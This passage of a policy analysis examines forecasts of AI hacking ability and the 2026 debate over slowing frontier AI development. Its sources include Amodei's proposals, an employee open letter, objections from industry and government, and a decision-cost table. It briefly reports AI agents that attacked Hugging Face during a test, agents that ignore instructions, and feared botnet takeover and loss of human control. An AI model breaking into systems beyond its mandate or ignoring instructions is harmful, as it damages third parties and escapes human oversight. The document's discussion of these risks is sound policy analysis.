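CSIS advised every business that uses software to strengthen its defences "ideally in the next few months". This advice is sound as long as an early date is plausible. CSIS's own range began with the possibility that China already had the ability, and a company that acts six months too soon still ends up with fewer weaknesses. Financial authorities reasoned similarly. Semafor reported that, within days of the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury secretary summoned the heads of American banks to discuss the danger.

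Much of the longer-term advice would be sound whether attackers catch up in November or the following summer. IAPS recommends steady funding for the public databases of software weaknesses, rewards for people who find faults in open-source programs, and purchasing rules that favour secure software. CSIS wants a national system for tracking break-ins. Faster progress in AI makes these measures more urgent.

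The date matters most for organisations that can't update their systems quickly. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment, of whom only 15% installed updates at least monthly. Most sectors installed them quarterly or less often, and nearly half the respondents said a main reason was worry about stopping operations. A seven-month head start contains only two quarterly rounds of updates, and a four-month one may contain only one. An operator that knows it has one round left should use it for the systems attackers can reach most easily, even if this means an extra shutdown.

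Finding weaknesses faster can also increase the danger for these organisations. Once a developer releases a patch and discloses the fault, attackers can target anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The average time from disclosure to a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, according to figures that IAPS cites. A system that is updated quarterly can stay exposed for up to three months. Attackers don't need a model as strong as Mythos Preview to exploit a disclosed fault, so the deadline for fixing known weaknesses has already passed.

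Some industrial systems are so old that their makers no longer release patches. Even an accurate forecast of an attack six months away would leave little time to replace them, so their owners would have to disconnect them from other networks or watch them more closely. CSIS expects AI to help with this monitoring, but notes that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects.

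## How are the projections used in the argument over slowing AI development?

People who want to slow AI development use short-range projections to argue that little time is left. Their case has four premises:

1. AI capabilities will rise by a stated amount within months.
2. Safeguards will not improve fast enough to match.
3. The resulting harm could be severe or irreversible.
4. Slowing development is feasible, and the extra time would reduce the danger.

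A projection supports only the premise about how capable AI will become. A person can accept every trend line in METR's charts and still oppose a slowdown, or distrust them all and support one because today's models already seem too dangerous.

The best-known near-term claim comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. At the AI Security Institute's February growth rate, the time horizon for hacking rises 5.9-fold in a year. No published test shows whether agents with a horizon six times as long could seize the internet and hold it against people trying to stop them. The worry may be reasonable, but it rests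 on a judgement about consequences as well as on the trend. It is also hard to check, because a year without such an attack would not prove that agents lacked the ability.

The evidence about safeguards consists mostly of incidents. Amodei points to the Hugging Face attack and to milder cases at other companies, including his own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These fixes suggest that its defences had been weak but that it could improve them. They don't show how fast safeguards are improving compared with capabilities.

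### What the advocates ask for

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a release. He opposed stricter measures at that point, writing "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He had learned from Anthropic's safety policy that rules written too early can misfire. He thought that under a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the effort could easily go to things that turn out to matter very little.

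On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They concede that "it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", in a passage thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Their request doesn't depend on a precise projection, because the tools take time to build and having them ready would be far less disruptive than an unnecessary slowdown.

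By September Amodei had gone further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful ones. But he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

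In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law to control the pace of development. Diario TI describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop later ones, with an exception for safety work. Regulators could also stop the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei gave no values for these thresholds. The rules would apply to existing models, so they would work the same way if his September projection proved wrong.

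Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the time horizon doubles every four months, losing six weeks of progress lowers it by about 21%, which is too little to see on METR's chart. Six weeks is also only about a ninth of the extra year that Amodei hoped for.

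The forecasters who expect the fastest progress want a full pause. After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make an automated AI researcher safe. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano wants companies to stop improving their most advanced algorithms until security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) are good enough to continue. Christiano wants better security because someone could steal a dangerous model and keep developing it after the company had stopped.

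### Who gains from a slowdown?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and investors have reason to care about its growth and its reputation for safety. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company released two frontier models the same month it announced the training delay. In a list that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, also points to deals for $500 billion of computing power and to a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos and supporting limits on chip exports.

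A coordinated slowdown could protect the companies already ahead. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His opponents also have interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use and Meta is trying to catch up. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a good reason to demand evidence from everyone.

### Are the projections too uncertain?

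Ramez Naam's comparison of forecasts with real work at OpenAI and Google is the best evidence for this objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he also calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold METR's most compelling evidence while announcing that AI may soon double its pace. A government asked to accept the drawbacks of a slowdown could fairly insist on seeing that evidence first.

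In *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to drastic measures. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, policies designed to contain an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse, for example by increasing inequality. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They wrote this before AI agents had broken into real companies.

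The reply to Naam is that his largest gaps concern tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, while an attacker who can keep trying needs far less reliability. Projections can also be too low, as were the hacking projections that can be checked. But these points do little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who mainly dispute how quickly new abilities change the world.

### Would slowing hand the lead to China?

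President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also argued that slowing down would give China the advantage, TRT Haber reports in *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. China showed little interest in joining and dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

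A mutual slowdown would be hard to verify. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anyone who secretly continued development could take the lead, and past arms-control systems took decades to build. Goldstein thinks enforcement would require controlling the supply of AI chips.

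Amodei proposes slowing AI development while holding China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against copying models through their outputs. Lifland and colleagues add that racing ahead may not preserve the lead over China, because China could probably steal the training methods for an automated researcher.

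Trump's objection is weak against a short slowdown but much stronger against a long one that only American companies observe. If open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up between a fifth and a third of the four-to-seven-month lead mentioned earlier, and a one-year delay would use up all of it. Developers who rely on copying American models would slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

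### Do faster models help defenders?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the US to develop AI "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He thinks speed and safety are compatible. Better models help people find and fix weaknesses in software, and Amodei agrees that AI is likely to be among the best defences against dangerous AI.

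But defenders need time to install the repairs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for pacing development, saying society may need time to "harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The benefit to defenders is a better argument for giving them new models first than for developing them as fast as possible. Amodei's waiting period is compatible with early access for defenders because it exempts safety work.

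Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies will slow down by themselves when safety requires it. He reasons that users won't want agents that ignore instructions and that companies are liable for the harm they cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking competitors to do the same. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators and says Meta directs most of its computing power to products instead of self-improving AI.

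These incentives are real, but they work best when customers are the ones harmed. An OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face without involving customers. Liability also can't fully deter a company from causing more damage than it could pay for. According to Diario TI, Amodei replies that one company that breaks the rules could endanger everyone, so compliance has to be compulsory.

### Do the risk figures have a scientific basis?

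Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a "0% chance AI will end the world by 2030"*. The two figures cover different periods, and neither is based on a measured trend.

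Critics are right that such figures lack a scientific basis, and Christiano has said much the same about his own. But the objection applies equally to an estimate of zero, which requires more certainty than one of 10%. Huang's practical advice has been less absolute than his 0% estimate. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that only weeks earlier Huang had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

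### Does an unreliable projection favour waiting?

Governments need an estimate of the costs to decide whether an unreliable projection is a reason to wait or a reason to take precautions in case the danger comes sooner than projected. The same applies to a company's safeguards.

Let p be the probability that a dangerous ability arrives within six months, before safeguards are ready. E is the cost of slowing too early, when the danger doesn't arrive. L is the cost of slowing too late, meaning the net harm that an earlier slowdown would have prevented. Slowing has the lower expected cost if:

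p × L > (1 − p) × E, or p > E / (E + L)

The table applies this rule to four cases. All the costs are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Case | Too early (E) | Too late (L) | Slow if p exceeds | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay, serious harm | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | Wait | Slow | Slow |
| Short delay that rivals ignore | 10 | 20 | 33% | Wait | Wait | Slow |
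| Year-long pause, serious harm | 300 | 500 | 37.5% | Wait | Wait | Slow |
| Year-long pause, irreversible harm | 300 | 10,000 | 2.9% | Wait | Slow | Slow |

At a probability of 10%, the right decision depends entirely on how the losses from a delay compare with the harm it would prevent (L). If rivals don't slow down too, a delay prevents little harm, so L is small and the case for slowing is weak even though the danger is the same.

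If forecasters can't tell whether p is 2% or 18% and consider both equally likely, the average is still 10%, so the best decision today is the same as if they were sure of 10%. Their uncertainty matters only if they can reduce it in time. In the table's first case, slowing immediately has an expected cost of $9 billion. Learning the true probability at once would cut this to $6.1 billion. But if learning it takes a month, and a sixth of the six-month risk falls in that month, the expected cost is $9.1 billion, slightly more than that of slowing immediately.

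A better projection would settle only part of the dispute. Trump and Christiano could agree on the projection and still disagree about when to slow development, because Trump sees losing the lead over China as a harm of slowing too early, while Christiano sees permanently losing human control as a harm of slowing too late.

### What had governments done by December 2026?

By early December neither the US nor the Chinese government had ordered AI companies to slow their research. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration had encouraged companies to police themselves. In September the administration set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and agreed with AI companies on the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring companies to disclose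 more about safety.

The US government had intervened more forcefully in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Goldstein reports that the department cited undefined national security concerns. The executive order issued that month called for reviews of new models before release.

None of these acts appears to cite a projection of what AI will be able to do within months. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because it requires companies that sign it to make their own forecasts, but it doesn't adopt any particular one.

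Congress may pass laws in 2027, when Democrats take control. A legal limit on the pace of development would need an agreed way to measure that pace. According to thezvi, OpenAI proposed in November using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to track during a model's initial training, but it would miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning afterwards.
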